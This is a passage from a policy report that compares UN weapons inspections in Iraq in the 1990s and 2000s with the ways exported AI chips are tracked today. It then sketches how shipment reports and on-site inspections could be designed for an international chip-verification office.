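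Inspectors had uncovered part of what Iraq was hiding before Kamal defected, though his defection brought out in two weeks much that they had failed to establish in four years. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* dates the end of the biological cover-up to early 1995, when UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its evidence. Iraq had admitted an offensive programme five weeks before Kamal left. UNSCOM later credited its inspections with exposing the engine production as well. It had identified machinery for that project, and in the spring of 1995 its cameras recorded Iraqi staff still using the machines after UNSCOM had ordered them to stop. But Iraq acknowledged making complete engines only after Kamal's departure. By 1999 UNSCOM accepted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that its own favourable reports had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face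 value.

### The J-1 project

J-1 was Iraq's secret project to convert its Volga anti-aircraft missiles to hit ground targets. Iraq worked on it after accepting the ceasefire terms and did not tell UNSCOM until 1995, more than two years after the work had supposedly ended. The Washington Institute, a think tank that calls the project G-1, reports several covert flight tests up to April 1993. Iraq said only that the missile's range was more than 100 kilometres, while UNSCOM judged that it could exceed the 150-kilometre limit.

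In November 1995, three months after promising complete openness, Iraq submitted a missile declaration of more than 2,500 pages and called it final. It omitted J-1, according to the United Nations report of December 1995. Iraq acknowledged the project within the following month.

If Iraq's dates are right, J-1 ended before UNSCOM had resident missile inspectors in Baghdad, so it is not a fair test of their work. But J-1 undermined the assumption that the government had decided to obey, because Iraq had run the missile programme while UNSCOM teams were visiting the country and then left it out of the declarations the new monitoring depended on.

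In October 1995 UNSCOM called the monitoring system "robust and fundamentally sound" and said it had caught Iraqi evasion before any serious damage was done. But by its 1999 review, UNSCOM had concluded that a system built for a cooperative country needed much more searching to work in an uncooperative one.

### Obstruction

Iraq mostly let the resident inspectors do their daily work. Even in April 1998, UNSCOM described Iraq's cooperation with this work as generally satisfactory, and incidents as few compared with the number of inspections. However, the incidents tended to involve information that inspectors could not get any other way.

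The National Monitoring Directorate, which had been altering the factories' declarations, also supplied the escorts for inspections. According to the United Nations report of April 1997, the directorate limited the days and hours when escorts were available, then told sites to refuse entry to inspectors who came without one. Escorts interrupted interviews and told staff to give wrong answers. The directorate also tried to require its approval before inspectors took documents from a site. Iraq tracked the inspectors closely enough to work out when and where they were unlikely to come, so anyone with something to hide could work on it safely at those times.

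Iraq threatened to shoot down UNSCOM helicopters that left the route Iraq wanted them to fly, and Iraqis on board tried to seize the controls. Iraq also refused for almost four months, until February 1997, to let UNSCOM take pieces of destroyed missiles abroad for analysis. UNSCOM needed the pieces to check Iraq's claim about how many missiles it had destroyed in 1991.

Iraq also missed the November 1991 deadline that the monitoring plans set for a law against banned weapons work. Iraqi officials repeatedly said the law was with the president's office and would pass within days or weeks, but it had not passed when UNSCOM wrote its closing report in January 1999. Iraq banned this work by presidential decree in February 2003, a month before the invasion.

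### The crises of 1997 and 1998

On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that Americans could no longer take part in UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM refused to send teams without them, and Iraq blocked its inspections from 3 November. According to the United Nations report of April 1998, Iraqis then moved important dual-use equipment out of view of the cameras, and someone tampered with the camera system. The report also says that a team could not even change the cassettes in the chemical air samplers. Iraq expelled the American staff on 13 November, and UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their other inspectors the next day.

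Monitoring resumed on 22 November. UNSCOM asked where the missing equipment had been, and Iraq replied that UNSCOM did not need to know. Several inspections found no direct evidence that anyone had used the equipment for banned work, but inspectors could only examine the machines and their surroundings afterwards. Cameras and tags had shown that the equipment moved, but the system could not establish what Iraq had done with it over the three weeks.

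In January 1998 Iraq blocked another team after one day. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and signed an agreement on 23 February that reopened all sites, with special procedures for eight presidential compounds. Access improved for a while. In July inspectors at air force headquarters found a document on Iraq's use of chemical bombs in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector. The notes the team had managed to take suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared. If so, UNSCOM had used the wrong number to calculate how many remained in 1991.

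In August Iraq stopped inspections of new sites but allowed routine monitoring to continue. At the end of October it stopped that too. Inspectors returned in mid-November and stayed for a month, until the withdrawal and air strikes of December.

### Iraq's complaints and the spying allegations

Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, accused UNSCOM of rejecting Iraq's declarations because its staff were biased and technically incompetent. He also argued that UNSCOM should not suspect Iraq of hiding weapons just because documents were missing. In August 1998 Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either demonstrate that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, and that reversing it would risk serious error because Iraq controlled most of the evidence.

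UNSCOM had the better legal argument, and Iraq's record gave inspectors good reason to be suspicious. But Iraq was complaining about a real difficulty, since a government that has secretly destroyed its weapons may be unable to prove that it did, and inspectors it has repeatedly deceived have little reason to believe it.

Iraq also accused the Americans of using UNSCOM to spy, and called UNSCOM's borrowed U-2 a "US spy plane". The accusation was partly well founded. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. UNSCOM could at least connect that operation to its search for hidden weapons.

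In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported, citing its sources, that American technicians had set up equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The newspaper said that the eavesdropping had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM had not known of it. American officials refused to comment directly. Annan, Ekéus and Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied knowing of it.

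The spying gave Iraq a legitimate reason to fear inspectors at military sites, but it cannot explain Iraq's deceptions of 1991 to 1995, which came first. It also involved the same equipment that UNSCOM needed for remote monitoring. Because UNSCOM relied on borrowed staff and equipment, it could not vouch for what the lenders were doing.

### The Amorim panel

At the end of January 1999 the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to lead a panel on how to restart inspections. As Springer notes, 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was partly judging its own members' work.

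Despite the recent crises, the panel concluded in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1999* (1999) that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The IAEA had no indication that Iraq possessed nuclear weapons or any practical means of producing the material for them. The largest gaps were in the biological programme. The panel acknowledged that investigations of the remaining questions might be yielding less each year, and that inspectors could never verify everything.

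The panel proposed combining the search for old weapons and the monitoring of civilian sites in one "reinforced" monitoring system, on the assumption that Iraq had the knowledge to misuse any relevant material it obtained. Inspectors would visit military sites regularly and work from regional bases. The panel pointed out that Resolution 715 already gave inspectors the necessary powers, some of which UNSCOM had never fully used.

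The panel also addressed the spying problem, without mentioning the allegations. It recommended employing more inspectors directly through the UN and buying monitoring technology independently. Governments could give intelligence to the inspectors, but the relationship should be "one-way only". If trade grew, the panel wanted import monitoring to rely more on suppliers' reports. This made sense given Iraq's record, although it would have depended more on the governments that were still struggling to understand the lists.

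None of this could work without Iraq's consent, and the panel offered no way to get it. It warned that each month without inspectors made it harder to re-establish the baseline. The Council adopted much of the panel's approach that December in Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC and staffed it with UN employees. Iraq did not let the new inspectors in for almost three more years.

### Contract review without weapons inspectors

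From December 1998 to November 2002, the UN still had considerable control over what Iraq bought legally. Under the oil-for-food programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN account, and Iraq could spend the money only on contracts that the UN had processed. UNMOVIC took over the technical review of those contracts for dual-use items. A private inspection company checked goods as they crossed the border, and UN humanitarian staff tracked the distribution of many of them. Under a separate treaty, the IAEA made short annual visits to check declared nuclear material. But nobody could visit a factory to see whether an imported machine was making weapons.

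With no inspectors to examine the goods afterwards, the Sanctions Committee relied much more on the contract. Any member could place a sale on hold, and the United States placed most of the holds, often over possible military uses. By the spring of 2002, holds were blocking about $5 billion in contracts, including some for electricity and water equipment. This was close to what al-Anbari had predicted in 1991.

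In May 2002 the Council narrowed the review with Resolution 1409, which adopted the Goods Review List. The list ran to more than 300 pages and combined the dual-use items from the monitoring plans with other goods of possible military value, such as some heavy trucks and communications equipment. UNMOVIC and the IAEA had ten working days to check each contract against it. Contracts with no listed items and no military goods could go ahead without the Committee, which decided on any contract that contained a listed item.

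The list made the process faster and more predictable. It probably also made better use of UNMOVIC's experts, who could judge a pump's possible uses from its specifications much more easily than they could judge a buyer's intentions. But a buyer could still divert an approved pump after delivery. The review also covered only purchases made through the UN account, and Iraq had other money from smuggling oil to its neighbours, charging secret fees on oil sales and taking kickbacks from suppliers. The Iraq Survey Group, the mainly American, British and Australian team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, later estimated Iraq's illicit income from 1990 to 2003 at about $11 billion.

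### What UNMOVIC found in 2003

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, according to UNMOVIC's paper on unresolved disarmament issues. Iraq had agreed to them under threat of an American invasion, and it gave inspectors prompt access to almost every site. UNMOVIC carried out about 730 inspections at about 410 sites before it withdrew on 18 March 2003.

Its most important findings were about missiles. In January Hans Blix, its executive chairman, told the Security Council that Iraq had been importing missile goods for several years despite the sanctions, and as recently as the previous month. The imports included 380 rocket engines that Iraq could use in the Al Samoud 2, a larger version of the missile that UNSCOM had been monitoring. UNSCOM had also destroyed casting chambers for solid-fuel motors, and Iraq had rebuilt them.

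The engines came from the Volga, the same missile that Iraq had tried to convert in J-1. In November 1997 UNSCOM had told Iraq that it could not use certain Volga parts in its ground-to-ground missiles, because the work could help it convert the Volga to a banned range. Iraq disagreed, and the dispute was unresolved when the inspectors left. Five years later, Iraq's own test data showed that the Al Samoud 2 had flown further than 150 kilometres in 13 of 40 tests, and had once reached 183. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors withdrew.

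The engines were the kind of unreported import that UNSCOM had said it might miss. UNMOVIC learned of them within two months of returning, but its task was easier than the one UNSCOM had worried about, because Iraq was putting the engines into a declared missile at factories the inspectors already knew. Hundreds of engines stored in an unlisted warehouse could have gone undetected for much longer.

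UNMOVIC found a few old, empty chemical warheads but no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons. In March the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found in 2004

The Iraq Survey Group had advantages that UN inspectors never had, including captured documents, detained officials and no Iraqi government to obstruct it. Charles Duelfer, who led it when it reported in September 2004, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman and a member of the Amorim panel.

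The group found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. It also judged that Iraq had given up its biological weapons ambitions after UNSCOM demolished the Al Hakam factory in 1996. Kamal's statement in Amman and Iraq's central claim in 1998 had both been largely correct, though many of the declarations supporting Iraq's claim were false.

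UNSCOM's reports showed that it could not account for some weapons, but never established that those weapons existed. Many governments treated these as nearly the same finding. A monitoring system can lead to this error even when inspectors describe their findings carefully, because unexplained gaps look more suspicious once the inspected country has been caught lying.

The group confirmed that Iraq had imported at least 380 Volga missile engines, and traced them to Poland and possibly to Russia or Belarus. It also found designs for much longer-range missiles, each powered by a cluster of these engines. UNSCOM had said its monitoring could not be relied on to detect such early, small-scale work.

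Inspectors had also missed small undeclared laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service had run, mainly to test poisons for its own operations. In the summer of 2003 the group identified one inside Baghdad's central public health laboratory. An employee said that staff had moved secret papers to the director's house before an UNSCOM inspection in 1998, and had emptied the laboratory in December 2002. That is one person's account, but it fits UNSCOM's warning that a small team could remove evidence quickly.

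### Comparing the four periods

The UN's access and its information about imports changed several times, which allows a rough comparison.

| Period | Weapons inspectors in Iraq | Information on legal imports | What inspectors found | What they missed or learned late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to mid-1996 | Resident teams | Sanctions Committee decisions and suppliers' answers to questions | Evidence of the biological programme, and the ammonium perchlorate pilot plant | The gyroscopes delivered in July 1995 |
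| Mid-1996 to December 1998 | Resident teams, with interruptions | Notifications from Iraq and, from October 1996, from supplier governments | Hundreds of undeclared dual-use items, and listed imports bought outside the mechanism | At least one intelligence service laboratory |
| December 1998 to November 2002 | None | UN review of oil-for-food contracts | Nothing inside Iraq | The Volga engine imports and the rebuilt casting chambers |
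| November 2002 to March 2003 | UNMOVIC and IAEA teams | Contract review using the Goods Review List | The engines, the chambers and the Al Samoud 2's excess range | The laboratory emptied in December 2002 |

Adding notifications in 1996 made little visible difference to what inspectors found. They still made their main discoveries by visiting factories. Notifications may have discouraged some purchases, but nobody has a good estimate of how many, and a sale that never took place would leave little trace.

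The loss of inspectors seems to have mattered more. Iraq imported hundreds of engines and rebuilt destroyed equipment while the UN was closely reviewing its contracts. Inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing the engines at the missile plants years before UNMOVIC did. They might not have stopped the first shipment, since the gyroscopes had reached Iraq while UNSCOM was there.

Having both inspectors and import controls only partly explains UNMOVIC's quick results. Foreign troops were gathering in the region, and Iraq was giving access that it had refused to UNSCOM. UNMOVIC had also inherited eight years of UNSCOM's records on the sites and people involved. The comparison also does not establish that inspections stopped Iraq from reviving its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes, because according to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq did not revive them even in the four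 years without inspectors. It was still short of legal income and anxious to end the sanctions, and it may have expected the inspectors to return.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the system was never tested under normal trade. The notification system handled only a few transactions a month, all under the embargo. Oil-for-food reviewers later dealt with far more goods, worth roughly $30 billion by 2003, but the UN held Iraq's money and could refuse to pay, a control that the designers of Resolution 1051 had not planned to keep. In an open market, Iraq could have paid suppliers directly, and the joint unit would have had to find suspicious orders among thousands of ordinary ones, without the power to stop any. The Council lifted the trade embargo in May 2003, after the invasion removed the Iraqi government and while UNMOVIC's inspectors were out of the country.

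## How legally exported AI chips are tracked now

AI chips are already sold in the kind of open market that Iraq never reached. Private companies order thousands at a time, pay the seller directly and sometimes resell them, and no international body compares the paperwork.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them in California and has them made mainly in Taiwan. One chip is of little use for training a large AI model, so manufacturers mount several together, often eight, in a server, which is a computer with its own power supply, cooling and network connections. The buyer installs hundreds or thousands of servers in a data centre, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them all at once. To find a chip, an inspector usually has to find the server first.

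### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia wants 4,000 AI chips. The company is invented, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels and American export rules that the example follows. The company could order directly from Nvidia or from a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, but here it buys through a local reseller, which makes the trail longer.

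Private companies keep the first records. Each chip has a serial number and a unique cryptographic key in its hardware, so Nvidia can tell its chips apart. Nvidia sells the chips to an American server builder, which normally records which chips it puts in which server. The US government does not routinely see these records.

The US government learns of a sale of AI servers when the servers are about to leave the country, which is also when it knows the most about the chips. The exporter applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of dual-use items. The application gives the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Before shipping, the exporter or its freight company also files the details electronically and receives a number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all see the filing,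 but the government does not publish it.

The servers then go to a distributor. A few large companies, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, dominate this business. They rarely deal with the final customer and instead supply resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. Each company in the chain has invoices, transport documents and warehouse receipts, but only for its own part of the chain.

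American law still covers the servers after a foreign reseller buys them, and BIS can fine a foreign company that diverts them. Detecting a diversion is harder, because BIS would probably need help from the reseller's government to read the reseller's files or visit its warehouse. Nvidia and the server builder have little legal reason to track the servers after the reseller buys them, because they are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller was planning it. They must still ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

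When the servers reach the data centre, its staff record their arrival, and in most cases that record isn't shared with anyone outside. If the company sells a quarter of the servers to another Malaysian firm a year later, it may need BIS's permission. If it sells them without asking, BIS's records will still list 4,000 chips at the original address.

The electronic filing covers only goods that leave the United States, but manufacturers assemble many servers in Asia. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia can need the same BIS licence but produces no American export filing.

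BIS has only the seller's account, including what the seller has passed on from the buyer. That account may be accurate, but BIS has no form from the buyer's government to compare it with, whereas the joint unit had one for Iraq.

### What the Bureau of Industry and Security can check

BIS has more power over a sale than the joint unit had, because it can refuse a licence. Until recently, however, many sales did not need one. BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licensing system on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a high risk of diversion as the reason. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

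After shipment, BIS can visit the declared user to confirm that the goods arrived and are being used as the user said they would be. This is called an end-use check. Officials also make some visits before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business. An end-use check is the closest American equivalent to an UNSCOM inspection, but UNSCOM's resident teams returned to sites repeatedly, with a list of what should be there.

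BIS often has no such list. Its licence and export records show the total that sellers have shipped to a customer over time, but the general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory of what the customer still has. Suppose an official visits the Malaysian data centre after two years and counts 3,100 chips. The other 900 may have gone to another building, to a lawful buyer or to China.

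Breakdowns would not explain the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate the Malaysian company would have lost about 36 chips in two years. The official would have to visit to find the gap, but would then have good reason to ask questions, much as UNSCOM did when it compared Iraq's growth media with what its hospitals used.

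BIS is short of people and money for this work. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a small budget and outdated technology were making it hard for BIS to use even its existing checks in July 2026. They thought the $450 million that the Trump administration had requested from Congress for the bureau's next financial year would not close the gap. BIS has the authority to trace a shipment through its licence, invoices and transport documents, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so.

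One group of importers does have to account for its stock. In 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to foreign data centres. An operator that first passes a security review can receive chips under a general authorisation, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each order. In return, it must keep inventory logs, report to BIS every six months and accept visits by American officials.

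That is quite close to what Iraq had to do with its half-yearly declarations, except that these operators volunteer because they want faster deliveries, a privilege BIS can withdraw. A company that intends to divert chips would probably stay out of the programme and buy from a reseller. Most importers today have no comparable duty to tell BIS what they hold.

### The dummy servers

A list and a visit may not be enough if the inspector relies on labels. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, the California server builder. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) valued the servers in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion.

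According to the indictment, the conspirators illegally sent servers to China, then set up non-working replicas, repackaged with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, at the site where the real ones were supposed to be. Prosecutors say one defendant attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to the October report *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges.

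If the account is right, the paperwork and the inspection would have agreed on the correct number of boxes and the correct serial numbers, yet both would have been wrong. A manufacturer's sticker, unlike an UNSCOM tag, only identifies a product, and anyone with a decent printer can probably copy one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works, look for tampering with the labels, and compare the people they meet with names and credentials submitted beforehand.

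EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, a pattern that would have been familiar to UNSCOM. Court records also mention an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Testing every one would take an inspector days, so anyone preparing dummy servers can hope that the inspector will only walk along the racks.

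### Locating a chip by signal delay

A working AI chip can prove its identity in a way a sticker cannot, and engineers can use the same feature to estimate the chip's location.

A chip's location can be checked using a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a fresh message over the internet, the chip replies using its built-in key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The key identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light.

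In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so the greatest possible distance is

$$d_{\max} \approx 100\ \text{km} \times t,$$

where $t$ is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it is within about 200 kilometres. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds.

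A slow answer gives much less information about a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested network. The method works best when landmarks are close to where chips are supposed to be, so that a chip in the right place can easily answer quickly.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million, and that running a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The network's annual cost is more than the $900,000 a year that UNSCOM expected to spend on its cameras, but the landmarks could check far more items per dollar, and nobody would have to enter the building.

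An operator can defeat the check by sending traffic over a roundabout route, which adds delay and makes the chip's position vague. If the system judges distance by ordinary internet speeds, an unusually fast private connection can make a chip look closer than it is. Someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the measurements. More landmarks near high-risk countries would help, as would a registry of where each chip should be.

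The method also does not work during shipping, because a chip cannot respond until it is installed, powered and connected. A lorryload of servers could therefore disappear undetected between the port and the data centre, and the new owner could then keep the chips from ever responding. To notice that the chips had never started responding, someone would need a record of the shipment and when it was due to arrive.

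Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software of this kind, which measures communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Others had already built a basic prototype for its H100 chip. Nvidia's version was reportedly due to appear first on its newer Blackwell chips, as part of an optional software package. Honest operators may well want the package because it also helps them manage many machines. But smugglers can choose not to install it, so it is mainly useful to buyers who want to show that they have kept their chips.

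### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering making some form of verification compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether someone has diverted them.

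In the committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's site and location checks based on signal delay would both qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Depending on that choice, the law could create something like UNSCOM's inspections or a remote check with no inspectors.

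Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits do not have to be unannounced. The objection is fair because the organisers of the alleged Super Micro scheme needed time to set up their replicas. UNSCOM had a milder version of the same problem at distant sites.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, Foster's account fits with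 the software Nvidia is already building.

In mid-November, legislators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

### Customers who never touch the chips

Chips would also pass a location check if a company in a restricted country rented them over the internet. The servers would be where they should be, in Malaysia for example, while the customer trained its model from Beijing.

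For years, American export law mostly did not cover remote use of chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign data centre could therefore rent chips to customers who would have needed a licence to buy them.

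The rule of November 2026 closes part of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies with a parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them.

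Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator who takes on such a customer after delivery may need a licence, even if the original sale was lawful. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

The rule depends on operators checking who their customers are and who owns those customers. BIS could examine their accounts in an investigation, but it would learn little from the chips themselves about who had rented them.

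### Sales to China

China is subject to the strictest of these rules, but since January 2026 it has had a legal route to some powerful chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced its presumption against selling the H200 and comparable chips to China with a case-by-case review. The exporter has to provide a good deal of information before it can ship anything:

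- how many of the chips it has sold in the United States, with proof that the total computing power going to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers received
- how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the site
- a list of intended remote users based in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, or owned by companies there
- confirmation that neither the buyer nor any remote user is military or otherwise banned

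Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. UNSCOM had no such check before shipment. But the laboratory tests only what the chips can do, and the rule does not require it to record their serial numbers for later reference.

The published terms require much less once the chips are in China, with no inventory log, half-yearly report or schedule of visits. BIS said that it would "routinely confirm" the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thought appropriate, and it can attach further conditions to an individual licence. American officials depend on the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to arrange visits in China, which makes surprise inspections hard to carry out.

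BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, only slightly more than the joint unit handled for Iraq, although a single application can cover thousands of chips. Reviewing the applications should be manageable. Tracking the chips afterwards is harder, as tracking goods was for UNSCOM, and the published rule does little to help with this.

### Sales to the Gulf

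The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also need American licences for advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The department did not explain in its announcement what the companies had to report or how often, or whether American officials could count the chips on site. The government generally keeps the terms of individual licences confidential, so the actual conditions may be much stricter than the public description. Both companies want to keep buying American chips for years, which gives Washington considerable influence over them. Outsiders cannot tell how far it has used that influence to obtain inspection rights.

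### The two halves in each arrangement

The table shows how far each present arrangement has the two halves of the Iraqi system, reports and inspections.

| Arrangement | Reports | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licensed export | Yes, from the exporter, up to the time of shipment | Occasional end-use checks |
| Approved foreign data centre | Yes, with an inventory log and half-yearly reports from the operator | Yes, the operator agrees to visits |
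| US-owned sites in the five newly licensed countries | Yes, from the exporter, in place of a licence | Occasional end-use checks |
| H200-class sales to China | Yes, detailed, but mostly before shipment | Laboratory test before export, with no regular visits in the published terms |
| G42 and Humain | Yes, but the details are not public | Not public |
| Nvidia's location software | No shipment report | A remote check on working chips, if the customer installs it |
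| Chip Security Act, if passed | None specified in the definition of the mechanism | Site audits or remote checks, as the Commerce Department decides |

Only the approved data centres clearly have records from both the supplier and the recipient, and the recipient's reports come from the operator, not its government. BIS can compare an operator's log with its suppliers' export records. This helps detect mistakes by the operator, or lies it tells without a supplier's help, but is less useful if the supplier is involved in the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

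## Designing shipment reports and inspections for AI chips

An inspecting body would have to monitor AI chips roughly as UNSCOM, the IAEA and the joint unit monitored fermenters and machine tools to learn as much about every large importer in a country as BIS learns about the foreign data centres it approves.

Suppose a group of governments sets up a verification office, and a country that imports chips agrees to let the office's inspectors in. One data centre there has 8,000 AI chips when monitoring starts. Over the next year it receives 4,000 more, sends 200 to another data centre and retires 300. The example is invented, but most of the office's tasks have a counterpart in the monitoring of Iraq in the 1990s.

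### Choosing which chips to count

UNSCOM's chemical annex, read strictly, covered soap and paint. An office for AI chips could write a much narrower list, because it could define the chips by how fast they calculate, and few chips are fast enough to matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. The list would still need regular revision, as UNSCOM's did, because manufacturers make faster chips every year. A fixed speed threshold would cover more and more products, and the office would have to raise it or hire more inspectors.

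The office also has to decide how many chips an owner may keep unmonitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a very low limit. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far smarter than humans, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. The draft counts other chips in "H100-equivalents", so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

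The draft's threshold of 16 chips is based partly on how long that many chips would take to train a model. The draft bans training runs of more than $10^{24}$ calculations and leaves those below $10^{22}$ unmonitored. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, do about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second. At that rate, they would reach $10^{22}$ in about a week and $10^{24}$ in about two years. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would break the rule by accident. UNSCOM's 50-kilometre threshold for declaring missiles followed similar reasoning.

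Groups of chips as small as the MIRI limit would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty with fewer than 100. An office that only wanted to prevent large-scale smuggling could set the limit much higher. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote customers starts at about 750 H200 chips, which have nearly fifty times the computing power of the MIRI limit.

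### Taking the opening inventory

UNSCOM began with Iraq's declarations and then sent teams to see what was at each site. The verification office would do the same, starting from a list of every chip at the data centre, with its serial number and the server that holds it.

The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to submit such a register and require an update at least every 90 days, twice as often as Iraq's declarations. The register would also describe how the chips are networked, since linking chips lets them do work they could not do separately. Chips are easier to describe than fermenters, and every one already has a serial number, so the office might avoid the long exchanges over forms that UNSCOM had with Iraq in 1994. But 120 days still looks optimistic, since the draft's own appendix projects that the smallest groups it covers will take until the second year.

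The office has to choose between visiting every site before it accepts a list and accepting the lists first and sampling them later. UNSCOM tried to visit first, and its biological baselines took more than a year. For chips, the MIRI appendix proposes beginning with the largest data centres, which makes sense because they hold most of the chips and are the hardest to hide. Inspectors could also compare each list with chip makers' and server builders' sales to that owner over the previous few years. UNSCOM similarly learned how much growth medium Iraq had bought by asking the seller.

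The inspectors in the example accept 8,000 chips as the opening stock. If the operator actually owned 9,000, every later total would be 1,000 too low, even if all subsequent changes were recorded accurately.

### Collecting two notices for each shipment

The next task is to record the 4,000 new chips. In the Iraqi system, the joint unit had nothing to compare if neither the buyer nor the seller reported a sale.

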